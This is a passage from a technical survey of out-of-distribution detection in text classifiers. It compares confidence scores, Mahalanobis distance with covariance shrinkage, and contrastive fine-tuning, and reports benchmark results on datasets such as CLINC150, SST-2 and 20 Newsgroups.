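| Bag of words | 100 | 61 | 100 | 81 | 100 | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| Average, word2vec | 100 | 57 | 100 | 83 | 91 | 86.2 | 51.8 |
| Average, GloVe | 100 | 52 | 84 | 72 | 77 | 76.9 | 64.5 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 94 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 90 | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 90 | 85 | 88 | 82 | 82 | 85.4 | 60.4 |
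| Convolutional, word2vec | 61 | 65 | 75 | 63 | 70 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 71 | 63 | 56 | 63 | 63 | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | 39 | 37 | 43 | 38 | 56 | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT Base | 35 | 22 | 32 | 28 | 48 | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 29 | 23 | 29 | 28 | 44 | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 22 | 61 | 36 | 29 | 65 | 43.0 | 88.7 |

Several of the older models were no better than chance, and some were much worse on newsgroup posts. The bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17% on these posts, so it was usually more confident about a newsgroup post than about a film review. Reversing its score would have given 83%, the same as BERT Base, but nobody could have known to reverse it without seeing some of the posts. Post length may partly explain the low AUROC, since a bag-of-words model adds up a contribution from every word. But averaging removes that effect, and the model that averaged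 word2vec vectors still scored only 19%, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The transformers did much better on average. But even BERT Large, the best of them on this measure, would flag almost a third of ordinary film reviews if it were set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts.

### Size, distillation and pretraining data

Hendrycks and colleagues base their conclusions about model size, distillation and the diversity of pretraining data on OOD generalisation, not detection. When they trained classifiers on SST-2 and tested them on IMDB, for instance, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.8%, while that of the LSTM with word2vec fell from 87.5% to 78.0%. Larger versions of BERT and of ALBERT, another pretrained transformer, were no more robust than smaller ones. DistilBERT was less robust than BERT, and RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data, was more robust than BERT Large.

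The detection results support only some of these claims. BERT Large was barely better than BERT Base, though one pair of models is weak evidence about the effect of size. DistilBERT was worse than BERT Base on all five OOD sources by both measures, which fits the claim that distillation does harm, but DistilBERT is also the smaller network. The results for pretraining data are mixed. RoBERTa had the highest mean AUROC, by a negligible 0.3 points over BERT Large, but its false-alarm rate was much higher. On Multi30K its AUROC was 89% and its false-alarm rate was 61%. The false-alarm rate is measured at the threshold that flags all but the most confident 5% of the image descriptions, so a small number of descriptions with very high confidence can raise it sharply while hardly affecting the AUROC.

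### What the comparison leaves open

The transformers in this experiment differ from the older models in both architecture and pretraining. The study includes no transformer trained from scratch on SST-2 and no LSTM pretrained as a whole network, so it cannot show how much each difference contributes. Architecture can clearly matter, because the convolutional network's false-alarm rate was 25 points lower than the LSTM's when both used the same word2vec vectors. The amount of pretraining text does not explain the results on its own, because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, GloVe's vectors were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion.

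All five tests are cross-task shifts, and many of the OOD texts express no opinion. In a two-class sentiment classifier, MSP depends only on the gap between the positive and negative logits, and a neutral description of a photograph should produce a small gap whether or not it resembles the training data. The transformers may therefore have done well partly because they are better at distinguishing neutral text from praise or complaint. That ability would not help them detect an enthusiastic restaurant review, which is also OOD for a classifier trained on film reviews.

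### An independent benchmark

Baran et al. (2023) included restaurant reviews and several other shifts in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, five times on each in-distribution dataset with different random seeds, and compared eight scores that don't require changes to the classifier's training.

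The first ID dataset contained HuffPost headlines on seven news topics. The OOD texts were headlines on ten other topics, tweets, three sets of reviews, sentences in other languages, and nonsense headlines made by shuffling the words of all the headlines in a category. For semantic shift, classifiers trained on one broad area of 20 Newsgroups (computers, politics or sport) were tested on the other two. The background shift tests used SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, a collection of customer reviews also labelled positive or negative, with one dataset for training and the others for testing. The table shows the AUROC of three of the scores and, in the last column, MSP's FAR95 in its usual sense. The last two rows are averages over six pairs of datasets.

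| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | MSP | Energy | kNN | FAR95 of MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headlines | Headlines on other topics | 74.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Headlines | Tweets | 74.8 | 84.8 | 92.9 | 77.3 |
| Headlines | SST-2 | 84.2 | 92.6 | 96.4 | 61.3 |
| Headlines | IMDB | 96.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 19.6 |
| Headlines | Yelp | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 21.5 |
| Headlines | Other languages | 95.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 29.3 |
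| Headlines | Known topics, shuffled | 59.0 | 60.1 | 67.6 | 91.3 |
| Headlines | Other topics, shuffled | 80.5 | 84.9 | 88.7 | 75.2 |
| One newsgroup area | Another area | 93.0 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 45.0 |
| One set of reviews | Another set | 81.9 | 81.3 | 92.3 | 77.0 |

MSP was good at distinguishing long reviews and foreign-language text from English headlines. But its FAR95 was 82% for headlines on new topics, a more realistic problem for a classifier in use. The newsgroup tests also involve a semantic shift, but MSP did far better on them, probably because sport and computers have less in common than two sections of the same news site.

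Ambiguity among the known classes may also have contributed. The headline classifier was right only 82% of the time, so low confidence was normal for many familiar headlines. The newsgroup results may show the same effect. MSP was on average weakest with the computer classifier, the least accurate of the three at 89%, and strongest with the sport classifier, the most accurate at 97.5%. The energy score improved on MSP by about 5 points for computers and just over 1 point for sport. Three classifiers are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what Pearce and colleagues' account would predict.

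The energy score lost its advantage over maximum softmax probability (MSP) when the reviews came from a different source but the classes stayed the same. A Yelp complaint contains plenty of evidence for "negative", even for a classifier trained on film reviews, so scores based on the classifier's output are unlikely to flag it. With IMDB as the in-distribution data, MSP detected Yelp reviews with an AUROC of 76.0%, while kNN distance between embeddings reached 97.5%, which shows that the embeddings contained information about the difference between the datasets that the classification head did not use.

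kNN had a higher AUROC than MSP on every pair that Baran and colleagues tested, although not always a lower FAR95. When the classifier was trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB, the average FAR95 was 88% for kNN and 78% for MSP. A score called ViM, which combines the embedding with the logits, was the best on all six newsgroup pairs, but fell below MSP when headlines were the familiar text and IMDB or Yelp reviews the unfamiliar text. Two other newer methods, KL-Matching and DICE, had a lower AUROC than MSP on every pair. Baran and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers without tuning them for text, so these methods might do better with other settings. MSP thus remained a respectable baseline, but it was a poor choice for anyone who could store the embeddings.

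The benchmark covers only one pretrained model, and better representations can improve confidence scores too. When Li and colleagues applied MSP to several image classifiers, its FAR95 on one set of unfamiliar images ranged from 83% with a small ResNet to 56% with a large transformer pretrained with DINOv2. Even with the best model, MSP accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images.

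## Distance from known intents in dialogue systems

Unsupported requests to a chat assistant are hard to detect because messages are rarely longer than a sentence, and an unsupported request can differ from a supported one by a single word. A bank may have built a function for only one of "freeze my card" and "unfreeze my card", but customers will ask for both because they don't know which functions exist.

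### A dataset of unsupported requests

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, which became a standard test for this problem. Of its 23,700 short queries, 22,500 belong to 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries. The other 1,200 queries are out-of-scope, which means they belong to none of the intents. The dataset has 1,000 of these for testing and 100 each for training and validation.

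Crowd workers wrote questions and commands as if they were talking to an artificial assistant. The researchers grouped these into intents, then asked for rephrasings and for queries that fitted a given scenario. Some out-of-scope queries were mistakes by workers who tried to write a query for one of the 150 intents but wrote one that matched none of them. Others came from prompts about topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four queries from each prompt. Only about 69% of the queries from these prompts were out of scope, so people who knew the full list of intents had to check them.

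Workers wrote the in-scope and out-of-scope queries in the same way, so the two are similar in style and differ mainly in meaning. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, while "create a contact labeled mom" is not.

When Larson and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and set a threshold on its top probability, it classified 96.2% of in-scope queries correctly but caught only 52.3% of out-of-scope queries. Their choice of threshold probably explains much of this gap. They picked the value with the best validation score over all intents, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. Because the validation set had 3,000 in-scope queries and only 100 out-of-scope ones, catching more out-of-scope queries had little effect on that score.

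*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports a similar recall of 58.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, with an F1 score of 73.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the precision must have been about 98%. With so few false alarms, RoBERTa could probably catch more out-of-scope queries if it flagged queries more readily.

### Fine-tuned transformers with Mahalanobis distance

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) compared detectors trained only on ID utterances, using three intent datasets: CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS. ROSTD has about 30,000 training utterances in 12 classes, which a coarse version merges into three. Its OOD utterances are mostly subjective, vague or very emotional remarks. SNIPS has seven intents and no OOD utterances, so they held out some intents at random as OOD, kept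 about 75% of the data as ID, and averaged the results over the splits.

The encoders ranged from a bag-of-words model, through convolutional and LSTM networks built on GloVe vectors, to several sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. The scores were MSP, Mahalanobis distance and a likelihood ratio, which had been the best earlier method for dialogue data. The likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that two language models assign to an utterance. One model is trained on the ID utterances and the other on the same utterances with random noise added, so the second learns general word statistics but less of the meaning. An utterance gets a high OOD score if the first model assigns it a probability hardly higher than the second does.

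The table gives AUROC in per cent, with FAR95 in brackets. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Detector | CLINC150 | ROSTD | ROSTD, coarse | SNIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words, MSP | 91.5 (43.9) | 94.2 (25.8) | 98.0 (6.6) | 92.4 (41.6) |
| LSTM, MSP | 90.9 (50.7) | 73.7 (57.4) | 86.3 (32.0) | 81.7 (59.0) |
| Convolutional, MSP | 94.1 (24.4) | 95.2 (32.5) | 97.0 (10.4) | 93.7 (20.2) |
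| Convolutional, Mahalanobis | 95.2 (27.8) | 98.1 (7.8) | 99.0 (4.6) | 87.1 (37.8) |
| Likelihood ratio | 91.4 (39.9) | 97.7 (9.3) | 97.7 (9.1) | 83.5 (58.1) |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1 (12.5) | 99.3 (1.8) | 99.2 (1.7) | 95.3 (18.2) |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 (7.3) | 99.8 (1.0) | 99.8 (0.7) | 97.6 (11.2) |

Fine-tuned RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance did best on every dataset. On CLINC150, the encoder mattered more than the score. Replacing the convolutional network with RoBERTa cut the FAR95 of MSP by about 12 points, and replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance cut it by another 5. With the convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on SNIPS, so its performance depends on the quality of the embeddings. RoBERTa's FAR95 on SNIPS had a standard deviation of about 10 points, because some held-out intents are much easier to detect than others.

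Podolskiy and colleagues also found that distilled versions of BERT and RoBERTa detected OOD utterances about as well as the full models when they used Mahalanobis distance, but not when they used MSP. This is useful for developers who need a model small enough to run on a phone.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested BERT on CLINC150 and found that fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 75.5% to 97.9%. MSP reached 97.0% with the same fine-tuned model, so the two scores were again close. The unknown intents in CLINC150 are semantic shifts, and fine-tuning can worsen detection of background shifts.

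### Requests close to a known intent

Some of the remaining errors on CLINC150 come from mislabeled queries. Podolskiy and colleagues found a request for today's weather forecast among the out-of-scope queries, although the dataset has a weather intent. In other cases, the detector confused an out-of-scope query with a known intent. It accepted "read my friend's text message" because CLINC150 has an intent for sending texts, and it matched a question about an actress's age with the intent for asking how old the assistant is. On SNIPS, results dropped sharply when one of two similar intents was in-distribution and the other out-of-distribution. The researchers call such pairs the greatest challenge for the method.

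CLINC150 may contain too few out-of-scope queries that resemble known intents to measure how well a single-domain system detects them. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) examined 100 of its out-of-scope queries and found four related to banking and none related to credit cards. Larson and colleagues, who created the dataset, describe its out-of-scope queries as often similar in topic to in-scope ones. Both can be true because a query unrelated to banking may still resemble an intent in another of the dataset's domains. But most of these queries are far off topic for a bank's assistant, which covers only banking.

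Zhang and colleagues built a harder test by removing five of CLINC150's 15 banking intents, including "transfer" and "freeze account", and using them as OOD data. They chose intents that resembled some of the ten they kept. With five training examples per intent and a threshold on the top probability, RoBERTa detected 97.0% of the original out-of-scope queries but only 78.4% of the queries from the removed intents. The researchers tuned the threshold on examples of each kind of OOD query, so a developer without such examples might do worse.

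They also checked whether shared keywords caused the errors. One confused pair was "bill due", which they had removed, and "bill balance", which they had kept. They masked the five words the two intents shared most often, including "bill", "pay" and "due". This left little of one query about a water bill beyond "what day" and "my water", but RoBERTa still assigned it to "bill balance" with a probability of 0.84. These experiments tested only confidence, so they don't show how well Mahalanobis distance would handle the same queries.

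### The geometry of fine-tuned embeddings

Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the success of Mahalanobis distance to how fine-tuning arranges the embeddings. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150, the class means were nearly perpendicular, with pairwise cosine similarities averaging 0 (standard deviation 0.08). Their lengths varied by only about 1%, and utterances had an average similarity of 0.96 to their class mean, so the ID embeddings form 150 tight clusters on a sphere. The convolutional network's class means were less distinct, with an average similarity of 0.35, and their lengths varied by about 6%.

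The 150 class means span at most 149 dimensions around their overall mean, while even the smaller RoBERTa's embeddings have 768 dimensions. If every familiar utterance lies close to a class mean, familiar utterances hardly vary in the remaining directions. An unfamiliar utterance may differ from them in those directions, since fine-tuning has moved only the training utterances close to the class means.

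Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to departures of this kind. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write it as a sum over principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the ID embeddings vary along them:

Mahalanobis score = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

Here yᵢ is the input's deviation along component i, and λᵢ is the variance of the ID embeddings along that component. A deviation of 0.5 adds 0.06 to the score if the variance is 4, but 25 if the variance is 0.01. Squared Euclidean distance would add 0.25 in both cases.

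When Podolskiy and colleagues plotted these terms for each CLINC150 test utterance, the terms after the 150th clearly separated OOD from ID utterances in the fine-tuned RoBERTa. The separation was weaker in the convolutional network and almost invisible in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. Euclidean distance detected OOD utterances much less well than Mahalanobis distance. A marginal version of Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the overall mean and ignores the classes, did about as well as the original, and so did versions that leave out the high-variance components.

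Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the same with an image classifier trained on ten kinds of object and tested on photographs of house numbers. The components that were nearly useless for classifying the objects were better for detecting the house numbers. The nine components with the most variance gave a classification accuracy of 94.1% but a detection AUROC of only 88.1%. The other 503 gave an accuracy of only 20.5% but an AUROC of 94.1%.

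Tight clusters alone do not explain why RoBERTa did better. On ROSTD and SNIPS, the convolutional network placed utterances as close to their class means as RoBERTa did, yet it detected OOD utterances less well. The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of geometry.

Ren and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that pretrained embeddings contain many features that do not differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs and that add noise to the distance. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID embeddings. Along directions where the classes have the same mean, the two distances are equal and cancel. For BERT without fine-tuning, the relative distance raised the AUROC on CLINC150 from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning, it made almost no difference (97.6% against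 97.9%), so they suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the disruptive features.

The two explanations emphasise different directions. Subtracting the second distance should remove most of the signal from the low-variance directions that Podolskiy and colleagues consider important, but the relative distance still reached 97.6%. Unfamiliar utterances therefore probably differ from familiar ones in both groups of directions. For example, a query that shares features with two intents might land between their clusters without leaving the space that the class means span.

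### Estimating covariance from a few examples

A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct entries. CLINC150 provides 15,000 training queries for estimating them, but developers starting a new chatbot may have only five examples per intent, which researchers call a five-shot setting.

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared Mahalanobis distance with MSP on image classifiers. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC on 14 of 16 dataset pairs with all the training data, but on only seven with a tenth of it. They attributed the decline to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix.

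Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested this explanation on text in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. Five examples for each of ROSTD's 12 classes make 60 embeddings, and 60 points vary around their mean in at most 59 directions. The embeddings have 768 dimensions, so the estimated variance in the other 709 directions is zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse. A pseudo-inverse gives these directions a weight of zero, so an utterance could deviate along them by any amount without changing its score. The low-variance directions that seemed useful with plenty of data can therefore contribute nothing to the distance.

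In one experiment, RoBERTa was fine-tuned on 60 utterances, and only the number of embeddings used to estimate the covariance was varied. With the 60 training utterances, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 85.0% and a FAR95 of 75%. With about 30,000, the AUROC rose to 98.9% and the FAR95 fell to 5%, and most of the improvement came with the first 400. The five-shot model had therefore learned good enough embeddings, and the poor covariance estimate caused most of the errors. A bank with few labelled messages but many unlabelled ones might estimate the covariance from the unlabelled messages, although these would also include some unfamiliar requests.

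For developers without extra data, Talur and colleagues propose a standard statistical correction called shrinkage. It mixes the estimated matrix S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

S_shrunk = (1 − α) S + α (tr S / d) I

The trace, tr S, is the sum of the variances of all d coordinates, so tr S / d is the average variance. The correction moves every variance towards this average, which makes them all positive and the matrix invertible. The researchers set α to 0.1 in all experiments.

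Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the few training examples vary only horizontally, with a variance of 1. With a pseudo-inverse, an input 5 units above their mean has a distance of zero. The average variance is 0.5, so shrinkage with α = 0.1 changes the horizontal variance to 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 and the vertical variance to 0.05. The input's squared distance becomes 25/0.05 = 500, while an input 5 units to the side has a squared distance of 25/0.95, or about 26. This assumes that vertical deviations are very unusual, but five or ten examples may fail to show a direction in which familiar messages vary.

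The next table shows the five-shot AUROCs, averaged over 20 random choices of training examples. "Plain" means Mahalanobis distance with the uncorrected covariance.

| Dataset | Training examples | Plain | Shrinkage | Energy | MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROSTD, coarse | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
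| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 94.1 |

Shrinkage helped most when there were the fewest examples. On CLINC150, whose 150 intents provide 750 examples even in the five-shot setting, it added only half a point with five examples per intent and made no difference with ten. Two other corrections did about as well. One chooses α from the data, and the other sets the covariances between coordinates to zero.

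The corrected distance was slightly better than the energy score on three of the datasets and slightly worse on CLINC150. On ROSTD and SNIPS, its lead of 0.5 to 1.5 points was smaller than the standard deviation of about 3 points between runs. Shrinkage fixes a serious fault in the Mahalanobis distance, but in the five-shot setting it does not make the distance clearly better than scores that need no covariance matrix.

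Detection can become harder as a system gains intents, even though it then has more examples for estimating the covariance. When Talur and colleagues trained on subsets of CLINC150 with ten examples per intent, detection got worse as they added intents. As the number of intents rose from 3 to 20, the distance from an out-of-scope query to the nearest class mean fell by 20%, because each new intent added a cluster that the query might resemble.

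## Fine-tuning that pushes the known classes apart

An unfamiliar message should be easier to detect if the clusters of familiar ones are small and far apart, because less of the space is then close to a familiar message. Ordinary fine-tuning produces clusters only as a by-product. It minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. This loss is close to zero once the correct logit is well above the others, so lost-card messages can remain quite scattered as long as they stay on the right side of the boundary.

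Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second loss that acts directly on the distances between embeddings.

### Known classes as stand-ins

Zhou and colleagues use the known classes as stand-ins for the OOD inputs that developers lack. For the "lost card" class, for example, a question about a balance serves as an outsider. If fine-tuning moves balance questions and lost-card messages well apart, it may leave empty space around each cluster where messages of an unknown kind can fall. But the fine-tuning data contains no messages of an unknown kind, such as questions about pensions, and nothing prevents them from landing inside a cluster.

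A similar idea appeared earlier in image classification. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018) splits the classes into groups, for example 100 classes into five groups of 20, and trains one classifier per group, each treating a different group as OOD. The method still needed a few real OOD images to choose which version of each classifier to keep.

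*kFolden* (Li et al., 2021) applied a similar idea to text. It trains k models for k classes. Each model learns to classify k − 1 of the classes and to spread its probability evenly across them on texts from the remaining one. The detector averages the k outputs. With four classes, a lost-card message would ideally get a probability of 75% for "lost card", because three models are certain and the fourth doesn't have that class. An input that confuses all four models would get 25% for every class. The method can't work with two classes, because each model would have only one possible answer.

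The method of Zhou and colleagues needs only one network, and it can be used with two classes.

### Two contrastive losses

A contrastive loss compares pairs of examples within a batch, the small set of examples that the network processes before each update. Zhou and colleagues tested two such losses, each added to the usual one:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × contrastive loss

The weight λ was 2. The first candidate, the supervised contrastive loss, came from Gunel, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning*. They wanted more accurate classifiers, not better detectors, and reported gains of up to 10.7 points when RoBERTa-large had only 20 labelled examples. For an example i, the loss is

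ℓᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(uᵢ · uₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(uᵢ · uₐ / τ) ]

Here u is an embedding scaled to length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The sum over p covers P(i), the set of other examples in the batch with the same label as i, and the sum over a covers every example in the batch except i. The total loss is the average of ℓᵢ over the batch. The fraction is a softmax over the rest of the batch, so the loss is low when an example is much more similar to its own class than to the others.

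The temperature τ controls how much the hardest examples influence the loss. Suppose a lost-card message has a similarity of 0.9 to the only other lost-card message in the batch, 0.5 to a balance question and 0 to a disputed charge. With τ = 0.3, the value that Zhou and colleagues used, the exponentials are 20.1, 5.3 and 1, so the fraction is 76% and the loss is 0.27. The balance question accounts for 84% of what the two messages from other classes add to the denominator. With τ = 0.1 it would account for more than 99%, which illustrates why Gunel and colleagues say that a lower temperature gives more influence to examples that are hard to separate.

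The second candidate, the margin loss, uses squared distances between the unscaled embeddings z:

L_pos = Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σₚ ‖zᵢ − zₚ‖²

L_neg = Σᵢ (1/|N(i)|) Σₙ max(0, ξ − ‖zᵢ − zₙ‖²)

L_margin = (L_pos + L_neg) / (dM)

N(i) is the set of examples in the batch with a different label from i, d is the number of coordinates and M is the size of the batch. L_pos pulls examples of the same class together, and L_neg pushes two examples from different classes apart until their squared distance reaches the margin ξ. The margin is adaptive, recalculated for every batch as the largest squared distance between any two examples of the same class.

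A batch might contain four messages with two-dimensional embeddings. The lost-card messages A₁ and A₂ are at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the balance questions B₁ and B₂ are at (1, 0) and (2, 0). A₁ and A₂ are the same-class pair farthest apart, so ξ = 2² = 4.

| Pair | Same class | Squared distance | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₁, A₂ | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| B₁, B₂ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A₁, B₁ | No | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
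| A₁, B₂ | No | 4 | 0 |
| A₂, B₁ | No | 5 | 0 |
| A₂, B₂ | No | 8 | 0 |

Each same-class pair counts twice, once for each member, so L_pos = 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. For each message, L_neg averages over the two messages from outside its class, so the one penalised mixed-class pair contributes 3/2 for each member, giving L_neg = 3. The margin loss is (10 + 3)/(2 × 4) = 1.625.

If training moves A₂ to (0, 1) and leaves the other points in place, the largest squared distance within a class becomes 1, so ξ drops to 1. The distance between A₁ and B₁ is unchanged, but it is now large enough to incur no penalty. L_pos is 4, L_neg is 0, and the loss falls to 0.5.

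Developers do not have to choose an adaptive margin by hand. A fixed margin would depend on the scale of the embeddings, and they could not tune it without OOD examples. With the adaptive margin loss alone, however, the model could reach zero loss by giving every text the same embedding, because all distances and the margin would then be zero. Cross-entropy prevents this, because a classifier cannot tell classes apart if their embeddings are identical.

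### Results on texts from other tasks

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately on four ID datasets: the film-review collections SST-2 and IMDB, 20 Newsgroups, and TREC-10, a set of short factual questions in six classes based on the kind of answer they require. For each ID dataset, the OOD texts came from those of the four made for a different task, plus Multi30K, WMT16, RTE and SNLI, giving 26 ID–OOD pairs. They repeated training with five random seeds and selected models using only ID data.

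The next table gives the average AUROC and FAR95. The last column comes from *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022), which partially replicated the experiment with the smaller RoBERTa-base and also used five seeds.

| Detector | Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa-large | Chen, Bi and colleagues, RoBERTa-base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 94.1 / 35.0 | 91.7 / 41.6 |
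| Mahalanobis | 98.5 / 7.3 | 96.7 / 17.4 |
| Supervised contrastive loss, Mahalanobis | no general gain | 96.3 / 19.9 |
| Margin loss, Mahalanobis | 99.5 / 1.7 | 97.8 / 12.5 |

Most of the improvement over MSP came from the choice of score. Replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance lowered the FAR95 by almost 28 points without changing the training, and the margin loss then removed about three quarters of the remaining errors.

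The supervised contrastive loss did not help in general, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the margin loss's success to more compact representations. The supervised contrastive loss depends only on the direction of an embedding, so embeddings of the same class can still vary in length. The margin loss and Mahalanobis distance both use the unscaled embeddings, so both depend on length as well as direction. This may also be part of why only the margin loss made Mahalanobis distance more effective.

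Zhou and colleagues estimated the class means and the covariance from the ID validation set, not the training set. This avoids the unusually tight clusters of the training examples but leaves few examples for the estimates. Chen, Bi and colleagues list 545 validation questions for TREC-10. If Zhou and colleagues had the same number, the questions would vary around their six class means in at most 539 of RoBERTa-large's 1,024 dimensions, and the pseudo-inverse would ignore the rest. The dimensions it kept were evidently enough to detect text from other tasks.

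The replication shows that the gain from the margin loss is uneven. These are its FAR95 values with Mahalanobis distance:

| ID dataset | Cross-entropy only | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 48.8 | 49.0 | 29.4 |
| IMDB | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| TREC-10 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 15.8 | 21.6 | 18.5 |

Nearly all of the five-point average gain comes from SST-2. On 20 Newsgroups, the margin loss made detection slightly worse, even though 20 classes provide far more varied stand-ins for out-of-distribution text than SST-2's two. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on having varied stand-ins during training.

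Neither study found that fine-tuning this way hurt accuracy on in-distribution text. In the replication, for instance, the margin loss changed accuracy from 94.0% to 93.7% on SST-2 and from 84.5% to 84.6% on 20 Newsgroups.

Zhou and colleagues also found that larger pretrained models detected OOD text better than smaller ones, and that RoBERTa, which was pretrained on broader text, did better than BERT. Chen, Bi and colleagues got a different ranking from models fine-tuned with cross-entropy alone. With Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was about 96.7% for RoBERTa-base, 96.8% for RoBERTa-large and 97.5% for the smaller BERT. Their RoBERTa-large also scored 1.7 points lower than that of Zhou and colleagues with the same distance, so details of the training procedure can matter as much as the choice of model.

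### Evidence from intent detection

The supervised contrastive loss has done somewhat better in dialogue systems. In *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on the CLINC150 intents, first with this loss and then with cross-entropy. Their detector fitted a Gaussian to each intent. Its F1 score on out-of-scope queries rose from 66.2% to 68.0%, and the average variance within an intent fell by about a fifth. With an LSTM trained on a tenth of the data, the F1 score rose more, from 42.2% to 50.1%.

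These results do not isolate the effect of the loss, because Zeng and colleagues also trained on slightly perturbed copies of the queries, chosen to be as hard as possible for the classifier, and found that these copies contributed to the improvement. Still, the results are some evidence that contrastive training can help with a semantic shift, since the unknown intents in CLINC150 are written in the same style as the known ones.

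Compact classes may also have a disadvantage. *Watch the Neighbors* (2022) argues that pulling a whole class together loses the variety within it. For example, "I left my card on the train" and "someone stole my wallet" would end up with almost the same embedding. The paper instead proposes pulling each example only towards its nearest neighbours in the same class. Its goal is to sort unknown requests into new intents, which requires finer distinctions than flagging them does, so the objection may matter less for detection alone.

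### A class missing from the same dataset

Zhou and colleagues describe their results as "near-perfect", which is fair for text from other tasks. In a harder test, they left one class out of the training data and used its texts as the OOD inputs. No method, with or without a contrastive loss, reached an AUROC of 80% on TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups.

At an AUROC of 99.5%, the detector incorrectly ranks one in 200 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts. Below 80%, it misranks more than one pair in five, which is more than 40 times as often. Changing the test lowered AUROC by more than 19 points, while the gap between plain MSP and the best method on the cross-task test was only 5.4 points.

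The cross-task test is easier partly because of text length. Chen, Bi and colleagues give an average length of 10 words for a TREC-10 question and 289 for a newsgroup post, so a detector that only counted words could separate most of them. When the unfamiliar class comes from the same dataset, length and style no longer help. A TREC-10 classifier that has never seen questions about places must distinguish "What city has the most bridges?" from "What animal has the most teeth?", which its training did not require. In 20 Newsgroups, the missing group may closely resemble one of the remaining groups, as with the Macintosh posts that Balachandran's detectors failed to recognise.

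The near-perfect results came on text from other tasks, which is surprising because training should prepare the network better for a missing class. During training, other classes from the same dataset stand in for out-of-distribution text, and these differ from one another in meaning but hardly at all in style. A likely explanation is that the loss makes the network better at separating the known classes. This is of limited use for a missing class, whose texts may have just the features that place them in a known cluster.

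The kFolden method simulates missing classes even more directly, but its gains on them were small. Li, Li and colleagues tested it on news topics and on questions from Yahoo! Answers. The table gives the AUROC of RoBERTa, first with MSP and then with Mahalanobis distance. The "ensemble" column gives the results of averaging as many ordinary models as kFolden uses.

| Known topics | Unseen topics | MSP | Mahalanobis | Ensemble, Mahalanobis | kFolden, Mahalanobis |
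| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven Reuters topics | Three other Reuters topics | 67.4 | 68.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| World, sports, business, science and technology | US, Europe, Italy, software | 65.5 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| The same four | Entertainment, health, top stories, music | 82.5 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
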